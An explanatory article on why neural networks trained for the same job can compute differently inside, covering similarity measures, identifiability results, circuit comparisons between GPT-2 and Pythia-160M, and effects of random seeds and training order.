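# Why AI models built for the same job can work differently inside, and how to tell

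## What it means for two models to differ inside

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, and very little on rules that a programmer wrote. Two networks trained for the same task can earn almost the same score and still compute their answers in different ways. This is a problem for neuroscientists who compare artificial networks with brains. It is also a problem for interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, because it limits how much they can learn about one model by explaining another.

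Suppose a team has spent months studying model A. The team has a detector that reads one piece of information from the model's internals, a list of internal signals labeled by people, a diagram of the parts that do one particular job, and many test results. Then model B arrives, which does the same work about as well, and the team has to decide which of its findings about A also apply to B. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asked what would justify extending a claim about one language model to others, and concluded that the field has no clear principles for deciding.

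### The parts of a small text model

Model A is GPT-2, a text model that OpenAI released in 2019. Model B is Pythia-160M, from a family of open text models that the research group EleutherAI published with snapshots from many points in their training. Both models predict the next word. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", both should predict "Mary".

Both models first turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them into new lists for the next layer. The multipliers a layer uses to combine the lists are its *weights*, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The numbers a layer produces for a particular sentence are its *activations*, which change with the input. Attention heads, small units inside a layer, move most of the information between words by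 copying it from earlier words to later ones.

A *representation* is the pattern of activations that a model assigns to a set of inputs, including which inputs it places near each other. In a typical text model, "dog" lies close to "pet" and "furry" and far from "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). Researchers treat a list of activations as a point in a space with many dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space that stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers look for features with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into a dictionary of features. They also train *probes*, simple classifiers that read a piece of information out of the activations.

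A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes how to check one. Researchers run the model on the John-and-Mary sentence, but on every connection outside the proposed circuit they substitute activations from a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to explain the behaviour. Such a circuit often contains less than 5% of the model's connections. In the Pythia models, the circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that a name has already occurred. Others use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name into the answer, helped by heads that make the repeated name a less likely answer.

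A *training run* is the process that turns random starting weights into a finished model. Its *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in that process, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. The slightly broader term *build* means one trained model together with all the choices that produced it, including the hardware and software it runs on.

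### Three levels of comparison

Two models can agree or differ in their outputs, in their internal representations, and in their algorithms, the steps that lead from an input through those representations to an answer. Agreement at one of these levels is weak evidence of agreement at the others. This division draws partly on the work of David Marr, a vision scientist who in 1982 distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries it out.

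Two networks can produce the same output from different internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. It examines networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's entire output. One of these networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. The researchers gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce the error, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

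The bred network builds the skull from symmetric parts that appear in early layers, and one of its weights controls how far the mouth opens. The trained copy shows no such symmetry until its output layer, and changing any of its weights produced meaningless distortion. This is a toy example with only a handful of pictures, and the bred network came from a very unusual search process. It proves that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still work very differently inside, but it doesn't show how often that happens in text models.

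It is hard to infer a model's algorithm from its outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. The task has several obvious solutions, such as sorting the list and checking it, or counting and looking for duplicates. They hand-coded six such methods as transformers (the architecture of GPT-2 and Pythia) and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored above 96%, so accuracy would hardly distinguish them.

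Sun and Toneva told the methods apart using a score they call congruity. It compares one model with altered versions of itself, in which only the parts irrelevant to the task have changed, and with a second model. The score is near 1 if the second model's representations are as close to the first's as the altered versions' are, and near 0 if they are always farther away. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

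Similar representations do not guarantee that two models compute the same thing. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that learned to report an easy property of their input, a hard one, or both. In a network that reported both without error, the easy property accounted for more than half of the variation in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. As a result, this network scored as very similar to one that reported only the easy property, and very different from one that reported only the hard property, on a standard similarity measure.

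Under ordinary measures of similarity, two models can have similar representations but function differently, or function similarly with different representations, as Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed for small linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations do guarantee similar function on every task that can be derived from the input, using a much stricter definition of similarity that requires both representations to preserve the input itself. The converse does not hold, because two models can agree on a task while each discards different irrelevant details.

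Even when a model's algorithm stays the same, the heads that carry it out can change. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160M through 300 billion tokens of training. Layer 4, head 6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the three-step procedure survived. A description of what a particular head does may therefore be true for only part of a training run. They studied simple tasks in a single family of models, and they warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

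### A change of coordinates or a real difference

Much of the apparent difference between two models comes from storing the same information in different coordinates. For example, a layer of model A might store two quantities, *a* and *b*, in two units, while the same layer of model B stores *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The activations look different, and a probe that reads *a* from A's first unit would return *a* + *b* in B. But half the sum of B's two units is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so B's next layer, with suitably adjusted weights, can compute exactly what A's does.

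For this reason, the theory in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) treats two groups of units as having learned essentially the same representation if an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) turns one group's activations into the other's. Researchers must make the same allowance when they match a network to an algorithm. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the match often appears only after a transformation such as rotating the activations.

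Other differences remain however we translate one model's internals into the other's. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One network might compute "at least one is on" and "both are on" and subtract the second from the first, while another might compute "only the left is on" and "only the right is on" and add them.

| Left, right | Network 1: at least one, both | Network 2: only left, only right | Answer of both |
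|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| on, off | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| off, on | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| on, on | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same answer in every row. But Network 1 has the same activations for "only left" and "only right", while Network 2 has the same activations for "both off" and "both on". A probe that distinguishes "only left" from "only right" works perfectly on Network 2 but cannot work on Network 1, even if a map is applied to the activations first, because they are identical in those two cases. By contrast, the natural ways of representing a linear property (a weighted sum of the inputs) differ only by a linear change.

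The same doubt applied to Kumar and colleagues' skull networks. The trained copy's internals might have been orderly, and the researchers might have viewed them along the wrong axes. To check, they re-plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. They also moved the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways.

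### When two builds are incompatible

Two builds are *incompatible* with respect to a finding or a component when no simple map between their activations carries it from one to the other. A probe carries over if the translated version still reads the right information on inputs that weren't used to fit the map. A component carries over if the receiving model still does its job with the transplanted part. The same two builds can be compatible for one probe and incompatible for another, so the word "incompatible" always needs to be used with a named finding or component.

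The word "simple" matters here, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows. Researchers often test whether a network follows an algorithm by replacing some of its activations with those from another input and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They use a map to identify which activations correspond to which step. Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They then fitted flexible maps to language models with random weights, which cannot do the John-and-Mary task at all, and got a perfect score that came from the maps rather than the models.

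Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but there is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear form, which a linear map will miss. No principle settles how complex a map can be, so a team should state in advance which maps it allows. It should also test both directions. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a map that works only one way can give a false impression of sameness. For instance, model B may hold everything model A holds and more.

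Comparing two models requires deciding which property to compare, as well as how to match their parts. Trott distinguishes five things people might mean when they say two models have "the same" circuit: that parts in both models perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a claim about a head's exact layer and number should not carry over even between models with the same architecture.

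On the John-and-Mary task, Sun and Toneva measured an average congruity of 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. They could not explain some exceptions, including a higher score between Pythia-160M and the medium-sized GPT-2. Their method also requires a known circuit in each model.

The same kind of head can help one model and hurt another. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared. In the original circuit for this task, they push down "Mary", the correct answer. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they push down "John" instead, which helps. A team that learned to switch these heads off in the original model would probably make Pythia worse by doing the same there, even though the heads were correctly labelled in both.

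### Where the question comes from

This form of the question goes back to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). The researchers trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then ran the same images through all of them and, for each unit in one network, looked for the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated best with its own.

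In the first layer, 17% of the units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The other network may still represent the same feature across several units, as the sum-and-difference example shows, so Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit from a weighted mix of a few units in the other network. On average, fewer than five units were enough in the first layer, and between two and three in the second. The predictions were poor in the three deeper layers, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed there or their fitting method had failed.

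That uncertainty remains. The dispute now centres on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable models converge on one shared representation of the world. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, critics at the Swiss university EPFL attribute part of the apparent convergence to the way researchers measure it.

It makes sense for the team with model B to start with why models with equal outputs can work so differently inside, and then review the records of how the two models were built (training history, architecture, hardware and numerical software). Next, the team can measure how closely the models' representations agree, try to translate features from A to B, and compare how the two models reason and where they make mistakes. It can then decide, for each of its findings on A, whether to use it on B.

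## Why the same outputs can come from different internals

Researchers know exactly how much some small networks can differ inside and still give the same outputs, and they have partial answers for the last layer of a language model. There are also serious arguments that large models develop similar internals, though nothing strictly forces them to.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix W1, and the second multiplies the result by a matrix W2, so the output is W2·W1·*x*. Let W1 be [3 0; 0 4], where the semicolon separates the rows, and let W2 be [2 1]. The first hidden unit then holds three times the first input, the second holds four times the second input, and the output is six times the first input plus four times the second.

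For the inputs *p* = (1, 0), *q* = (0, 1) and *r* = (1, 1), the network's outputs are 6, 4 and 10. The hidden activations are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), the corners of a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

A matrix Q is invertible if another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo its effect. For any such Q, replacing W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. The table shows the result when Q swaps the hidden units, rotates the hidden space by about 53 degrees, or doubles the first unit.

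| Version | W1 | W2 | Hidden activations of *p*, *q*, *r* | Distances *p*–*q*, *p*–*r*, *q*–*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [3 0; 0 4] | [2 1] | (3, 0), (0, 4), (3, 4) | 5, 4, 3 |
| Swapped | [0 4; 3 0] | [1 2] | (0, 3), (4, 0), (4, 3) | 5, 4, 3 |
| Rotated | [1.8 −3.2; 2.4 2.4] | [0.4 2.2] | (1.8, 2.4), (−3.2, 2.4), (−1.4, 4.8) | 5, 4, 3 |
| Doubled | [6 0; 0 4] | [1 1] | (6, 0), (0, 4), (6, 4) | 7.2, 4, 6 |

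Swapping the units is harmless because it only relabels them. Rotation is nearly as harmless. Someone studying one unit at a time would see a difference, because each unit now mixes both inputs, but every distance and angle between inputs stays the same.

Doubling a unit changes the nearest neighbour of *r* from *q* to *p*. Any method that relies on distances would therefore give different results for two networks that behave identically. Interventions also have different effects, since adding 1 to the first hidden unit raises the output by 2 in the original network and by 1 in the doubled version. A linear probe can still work after all three changes, but only if the team first translates it with Q⁻¹.

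### Which of these changes real networks allow

Most networks apply a nonlinear step between layers, which removes some of this freedom. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, one unit at a time. If we rotate the activations before that step, the zeros fall in different places and the next layer can't undo the change. We can still swap units, or multiply a unit by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the output. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, for most ReLU networks, any other typical setting of the weights that computes exactly the same function differs only in these two ways. The doubling in the last row of the table is therefore still possible.

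Transformers can differ internally in more ways, because some of their parts are linear. An attention head selects which earlier words to copy from by computing one list of numbers for the current word, called a query, and one for each candidate word, called a key. It scores each candidate by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the results. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the scores stay exactly the same if every query is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every key by the inverse transpose of A. For instance, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key changes nothing the model does afterwards.

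One method used in working software saves memory by discarding stored keys that point in nearly the same direction as others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the angle between two keys depends on the arbitrary choice of A, so the method could discard different words in two models that compute the same function.

### Almost any geometry can fit the task

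So far every version of the example network has held the same information, but a hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores. The example network needs only one hidden number, 6 times the first input plus 4 times the second, yet the original version keeps the two inputs separate. Braun and colleagues worked out every setting of the weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error, and compared the resulting hidden layers.

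If a network only has to fit the training data, its hidden layer can arrange the inputs in almost any way. Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution to a task of learning where items belong in a hierarchy, in which the hidden activations draw the outline of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic because the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer depend on which solution the network happens to have.

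But if we also require the smallest weights, the training data determine the hidden layer except for rotations and reflections. In our example, the smallest-weight solution places *p*, *q* and *r* on a line at 2.23, 1.49 and 3.72. The distances between them are proportional to the differences between their outputs. The sum of the squared weights falls from 30 to about 14.4.

This network no longer distinguishes inputs that have the same output. For example, it maps (2, 0) and (0, 3), which both give 12, to the same point. As in the XOR example, no map can make a probe that reads the first input work, because that information is gone.

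Braun and colleagues then found that requiring a network to resist noise in its weights pushes it towards a layout that reflects the task, whereas requiring it to do well on new data or resist noise in its inputs does not. Small shifts in the second layer's weights cause errors that grow with the size of the hidden activations, and small shifts in the first layer's weights cause errors that grow with the size of the second layer's weights. The network most resistant to weight noise therefore keeps both small, which rules out carrying unnecessary information.

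They also moved step by step through a series of networks that all compute the same function. A decoder trained on the first network's hidden layer soon failed, although the outputs never changed. When they tried to predict one network's hidden layer from another's by linear regression, success depended mainly on the type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. A good linear fit between A and B would therefore be weak evidence that the models do the same thing.

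The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. This shows that such solutions exist in nonlinear networks, but not that ordinary training would find them.

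### When equal outputs do fix the internals

A statistical model is *identifiable* if you can work out its parameters from its behaviour. Neural networks aren't, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not the behaviour. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) asked in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* whether behaviour might still determine the representation.

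Their theorem covers models, including GPT-2, that turn activations into probabilities as follows. Let *f*(*x*) be the last layer's activations for a text *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be a list of numbers the model has learned for the word *y*. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score for *y*, and converts the scores of all words into probabilities.

Suppose two such models give every word the same probability after every text. The ratio of the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" is the same in both, and taking its logarithm gives a linear equation relating the two models' activations. If *f*(*x*) contains M numbers, M suitable pairs of words give M such equations. Solving them shows that one model's activations equal the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix, which is the same for every text.

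This argument needs enough variety among the possible outputs, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. There must be at least M + 1 possible outputs. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 activations in its last layer and about 50,000 possible tokens, so it should meet this condition easily. Our example network has one output for two hidden units, so its original and smallest-weight versions can have the same function without any invertible map between their hidden activations.

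The theorem guarantees that a linear translation exists between the two models' representations, but the translation can be any invertible matrix, including one that doubles a unit's activation, so distances between representations can differ from one model to the other. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed the need for the diversity condition and studied linear patterns, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" running parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They proved that, under suitable conditions, either every model with the same output probabilities has such a pattern or none does.

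These results concern the last layer, while much interpretability work looks at earlier ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that the earlier layers of two perfectly trained models also match, up to a rotation and a small error, if the later layers don't stretch or squash distances much. They note that this condition is hard to check in a real network.

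No model is trained perfectly on unlimited data, so Roeder and colleagues also ran experiments. In image models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the linear similarity between separately trained networks rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more closely related than their earlier ones.

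### Nearly equal outputs are a weaker guarantee

Two independently trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models whose probabilities are nearly equal by the usual measure, KL divergence, can still have dissimilar internal representations. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two models' probabilities, and it is closely related to the error that ordinary training reduces.

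Nielsen and colleagues' proof uses a pair of classifiers. Each class has an output vector, and each input points mostly towards the vector of its own class. The second classifier has the same vectors in a different order, so each class has different neighbours. As the vectors get longer, both classifiers put almost all their probability on the top class, and the order affects only how they divide the tiny remainder. When the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between their outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity of their activations, where 1 is an exact linear match, never rose above 0.001.

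Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Two runs of a CIFAR-10 classifier had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed "truck" between "automobile" and "ship" and the other between "automobile" and "horse". Their linear similarity was 0.55. This example illustrates the point more than it proves it, because the classifiers had to represent each image with only two numbers and their outputs were not especially close (KL divergence about 1.1).

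Closeness in logits, the raw scores a model turns into probabilities, does guarantee some internal similarity. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' logits are close enough on average, their last layers must be close to a linear match. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits, provided no probability is too close to zero, but the limit is too loose to be useful. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula multiplies the KL divergence by at least 23 million.

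This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy a larger "teacher". In the 2026 experiments, students trained to reduce KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the logits kept more of those concepts.

### The case for convergence

Models can differ inside for all these reasons, but they might still tend to be alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to expect this and a theory of what the models would be converging on.

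**More tasks leave fewer solutions.** Each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible for a model that can do many tasks. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text involves many tasks at once. Roeder and colleagues' theorem supports this, since each additional output word adds an equation that the activations must satisfy. But it also shows that the output vectors can always undo an invertible map of the activations, however many outputs we add. Extra tasks can therefore make two models hold the same information without making the distances between their activations agree. Huh and colleagues also accept that the argument applies only to general-purpose models. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

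**Larger models can reach the best solution.** If there is one best representation, small models may each miss it in a different way, while large ones can all reach it. Besides the CIFAR-10 results above, some evidence for this comes from Nielsen and colleagues, who trained twenty networks at each of several widths on a toy task and found that the wider networks had more similar representations. But the assumption of a single best representation is doubtful. Braun and colleagues found a continuous range of equally good ones in linear networks, and adding hidden units makes that range larger. Larger size therefore makes networks more alike only if something in training picks the same solution each time. Measurements of real models are also mixed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend with model size weakens as the test of agreement becomes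 stricter, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

**Training tends to find simple solutions.** Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to fit data in simple ways, and that this tendency grows with size. Some of it comes from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. Braun and colleagues' results partly support this, because requiring the smallest weights leaves only one layout. However, requiring small activations and small second-layer weights instead generally gives a different layout, so the result depends on which kind of simplicity training encourages. The solution may also depend on the architecture, and a well-known example is the different algorithms that small networks learn for modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock).

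Published results on weight decay conflict directly. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks placed inside a larger model. They proved that stochastic gradient descent drives two such networks to the same representation, up to a rotation, even when the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most equally good solutions lack this property, so it comes from the training process. Yet *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, proves that adding weight decay destroys the effect.

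That result may be compatible with the one on smallest weights, although the two seem to conflict. Braun and colleagues considered networks trained on the same data, and the layout of their smallest-weight solution depends partly on the statistics of the inputs. Two networks trained on different data could therefore each have a unique layout that differs from the other's. Either way, weight decay is a weak reason to expect convergence.

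### Do all models see the same world?

The three arguments above would explain why models converge, but not what they converge on. Huh and colleagues propose that models converge on a statistical model of the world, and prove a version of this for an idealised case.

Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and pictures and text are two ways of recording them. Some models learn by predicting which observations occur close together. Their ideal representation gives each pair of observations a similarity equal to their *pointwise mutual information*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often chance would predict. If two events each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time, they coincide five times as often as chance would predict, and the value is about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the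 co-occurrence rates are the same for pictures and text, so an image model and a text model of this kind would arrive at the same similarities.

The weakest assumption here is that data records the world without losing information. Huh and colleagues point out that a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how closely the models can agree. In a small test, language models matched vision models better when the captions were more detailed, as you would expect if that were true.

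Some philosophers and theorists object to the idea of a shared endpoint. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation. Huh and colleagues have a partial answer, since a model can match the table of pairwise similarities, but they offer it as only one candidate. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between two models agreeing with each other and either of them matching the true causes of the data, since two models trained on the same biased data could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

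This proof's assumptions also don't match models like GPT-2. In the idealised case, the model uses the same function for both observations it compares, and the resulting similarities determine the representation up to a rotation. GPT-2 compares activations with a separate set of output vectors, which can undo a stretch of the activations. Two such models could match perfectly on the world's statistics and still differ in the distances between their activations. The statistics also come from the training text, so A and B may not share them if they learned from different collections.

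### What to expect from models A and B

The exact theorems don't strictly apply to GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, because the two models divide text into different sets of tokens, but they are still a reasonable guide. A linear translation between the models is more likely to work at the last layer than at earlier ones. It is also more likely to work with larger models and more training data.

Matching accuracy is weak evidence that such a map exists. The team would learn more by comparing the models' raw scores on words that both vocabularies contain, including unlikely words. When both models assign nearly all the probability to the correct answer, training barely penalizes differences in how they score the other words, so differences in their internals may be easiest to miss on the inputs where both perform best.

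Distances, angles and the strength of an intervention must be measured again on B, because even a perfect linear translation may not preserve them. If a translated probe fails, the team should train a new probe directly on B's activations. If the new probe works, the information is in B's activations and the translation was wrong. If it also fails, B may not have kept the information.

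## Checking training history: random seeds, data order and starting weights

Two models with the same architecture can be trained very differently. A useful record of a training run lists the starting weights, the training data and their order, the random seed, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. It also identifies the checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) that the developers released. Developers make many models by copying an existing model and *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a narrower task. In that case the record should also include the name of the parent model and of any model that generated part of the training data.

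To find out what each item can change, researchers train one architecture many times and vary as little as possible between runs.

### Same test score, different rule

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, a text model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

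McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, in which the two sentences share their words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this one, guessing would score 50%, and the copies scored from 0.0% to 66.2%. The lowest-scoring copies answered as if a sentence implied any other sentence made from its words. All 100 copies did about equally well on the standard test, so it can't show which of them rely on this shortcut.

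Researchers call this problem *underspecification*. Several different rules fit the training data, and chance events in training determine which one a model learns. The copies still performed fairly consistently on five of the harder test's six main categories of examples. A team comparing models A and B needs test cases on which rival rules give different answers, because the models will mostly look the same on ordinary cases.

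Some models are much more sensitive to the seed than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test questions. Without that part, the paper estimates, the spread would be 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, a tenfold difference. Choosing a seed by its validation score hardly helped the smaller model, because the 15% of runs that did best on the validation data beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test.

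### Training the whole model again

McCoy and colleagues' copies shared everything BERT had learned before fine-tuning. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied what a seed can change over a whole training run. They trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Counting the original models, there are ten runs of each size, including Pythia-160M.

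Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar accuracy, with two exceptions. Their agreement on individual answers, measured with Cohen's kappa, was only moderate. Kappa is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Between seeds, it peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 updates, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at 143,000 updates. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about five in eight.

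The two exceptions were runs of the largest model. In both, the training error suddenly spiked and the final accuracy was clearly lower than in the other eight runs. Statistics of the weights, such as their average size, had drifted away from those of the normal runs long before the accuracy fell. But the researchers could reliably predict a poor result only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates, which limits the use of these statistics as an early warning. For a finished model, it is simpler to look for spikes in the training log.

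Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and found that the probes did about equally well on every seed. Because they fitted separate probes to each model, this shows that all the models hold the information, but not that a probe trained on one seed would work on another.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of these models, using five seeds of each size. Between roughly 16 and 256 updates, the models learn how common each word is, and their predictions become much more alike. Between 256 and 2,000 updates, they begin to use context, and their predictions move sharply apart, even though every model's error keeps falling. After that, their predictions slowly become more alike again. This happens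 faster in larger models, and the smallest models finish training about as far apart as they started.

Models trained from different random seeds end up making similar predictions on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They differ more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words their predictions are further apart after training than before it. This suggests comparing models on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The evidence comes from about 4,700 tokens of English text and from models no larger than 410 million parameters. The method also could not directly compare GPT-2 with Pythia, because they split text into different tokens.

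### The same job in a different layer

Seeds can also change which part of a model does a job. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the smallest Pythia model, which has 24 attention heads in six layers, works out the meaning of an ambiguous word. In "she liked the marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. One head in layer 3 directed an average of 0.76 of its attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning. Disabling this head and a similar one in the same layer made the model worse at judging which meanings were related, and the effect was larger than when the researchers disabled two other heads in that layer.

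The researchers then repeated the attention analysis on nine seeds of the model. In all nine, performance followed a very similar curve and the crucial heads changed most between 1,000 and 2,000 updates. Early in training, every seed developed a head that attended strongly to the clarifying word, but the head that did so most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They didn't disable the heads in the other seeds, so this comparison rests on attention patterns alone.

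It is also unclear whether the starting weights or the data moved the head, because each seed changed both. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, explain that their software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so each run saw sequences that no other run did. Rivière and Trott instead describe the seeds as having seen identical batches of text, which would leave the starting weights as the only cause. For Pythia-160M, the released models include three runs that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights, so a team could separate the two causes for model B.

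### When the order of lessons leaves a mark

A random seed determines how the training data is shuffled, but developers also choose the order deliberately, for example by training on general text first and code later. If two models trained on data in different orders still differ after the same further training, this is called *path dependence*.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with small image networks and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two copies of a network started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Networks tend to forget what they learned earlier, so each copy would have been best at the digits it learned last. To make the comparison fair, Mutlu then trained both copies on all ten digits, using the same images in the same order for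 the same number of updates.

Mutlu compared the models' internals using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs overall. The history score is 1 minus the CKA averaged over two hidden layers, so identical arrangements score 0. Mutlu decided in advance to treat two models as matched once their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both were at least 97%.

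Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates. Their average history score was 0.139 (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.153), and the two networks in a pair gave different answers to about 3.1% of the images. After 10,000 updates, the networks were wrong on about 1.5% of test images, while the disagreement across all 20 pairs was 2.7%, which suggests that the two networks in a pair made largely different mistakes.

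Mutlu trained five new pairs for 50,000 updates to see whether the difference would fade. The history score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. With only five pairs, Mutlu does not claim that the score keeps growing, but it showed no sign of shrinking.

Two further experiments narrow down what the score means. The first varied the orientation of the digits instead of splitting them into separate sets. One copy learned upright digits before digits turned by 90 degrees, and the other did the opposite. Each stage of training included all ten digits, and the matched pairs still had an average score of 0.162, so the effect doesn't depend on learning separate sets of digits.

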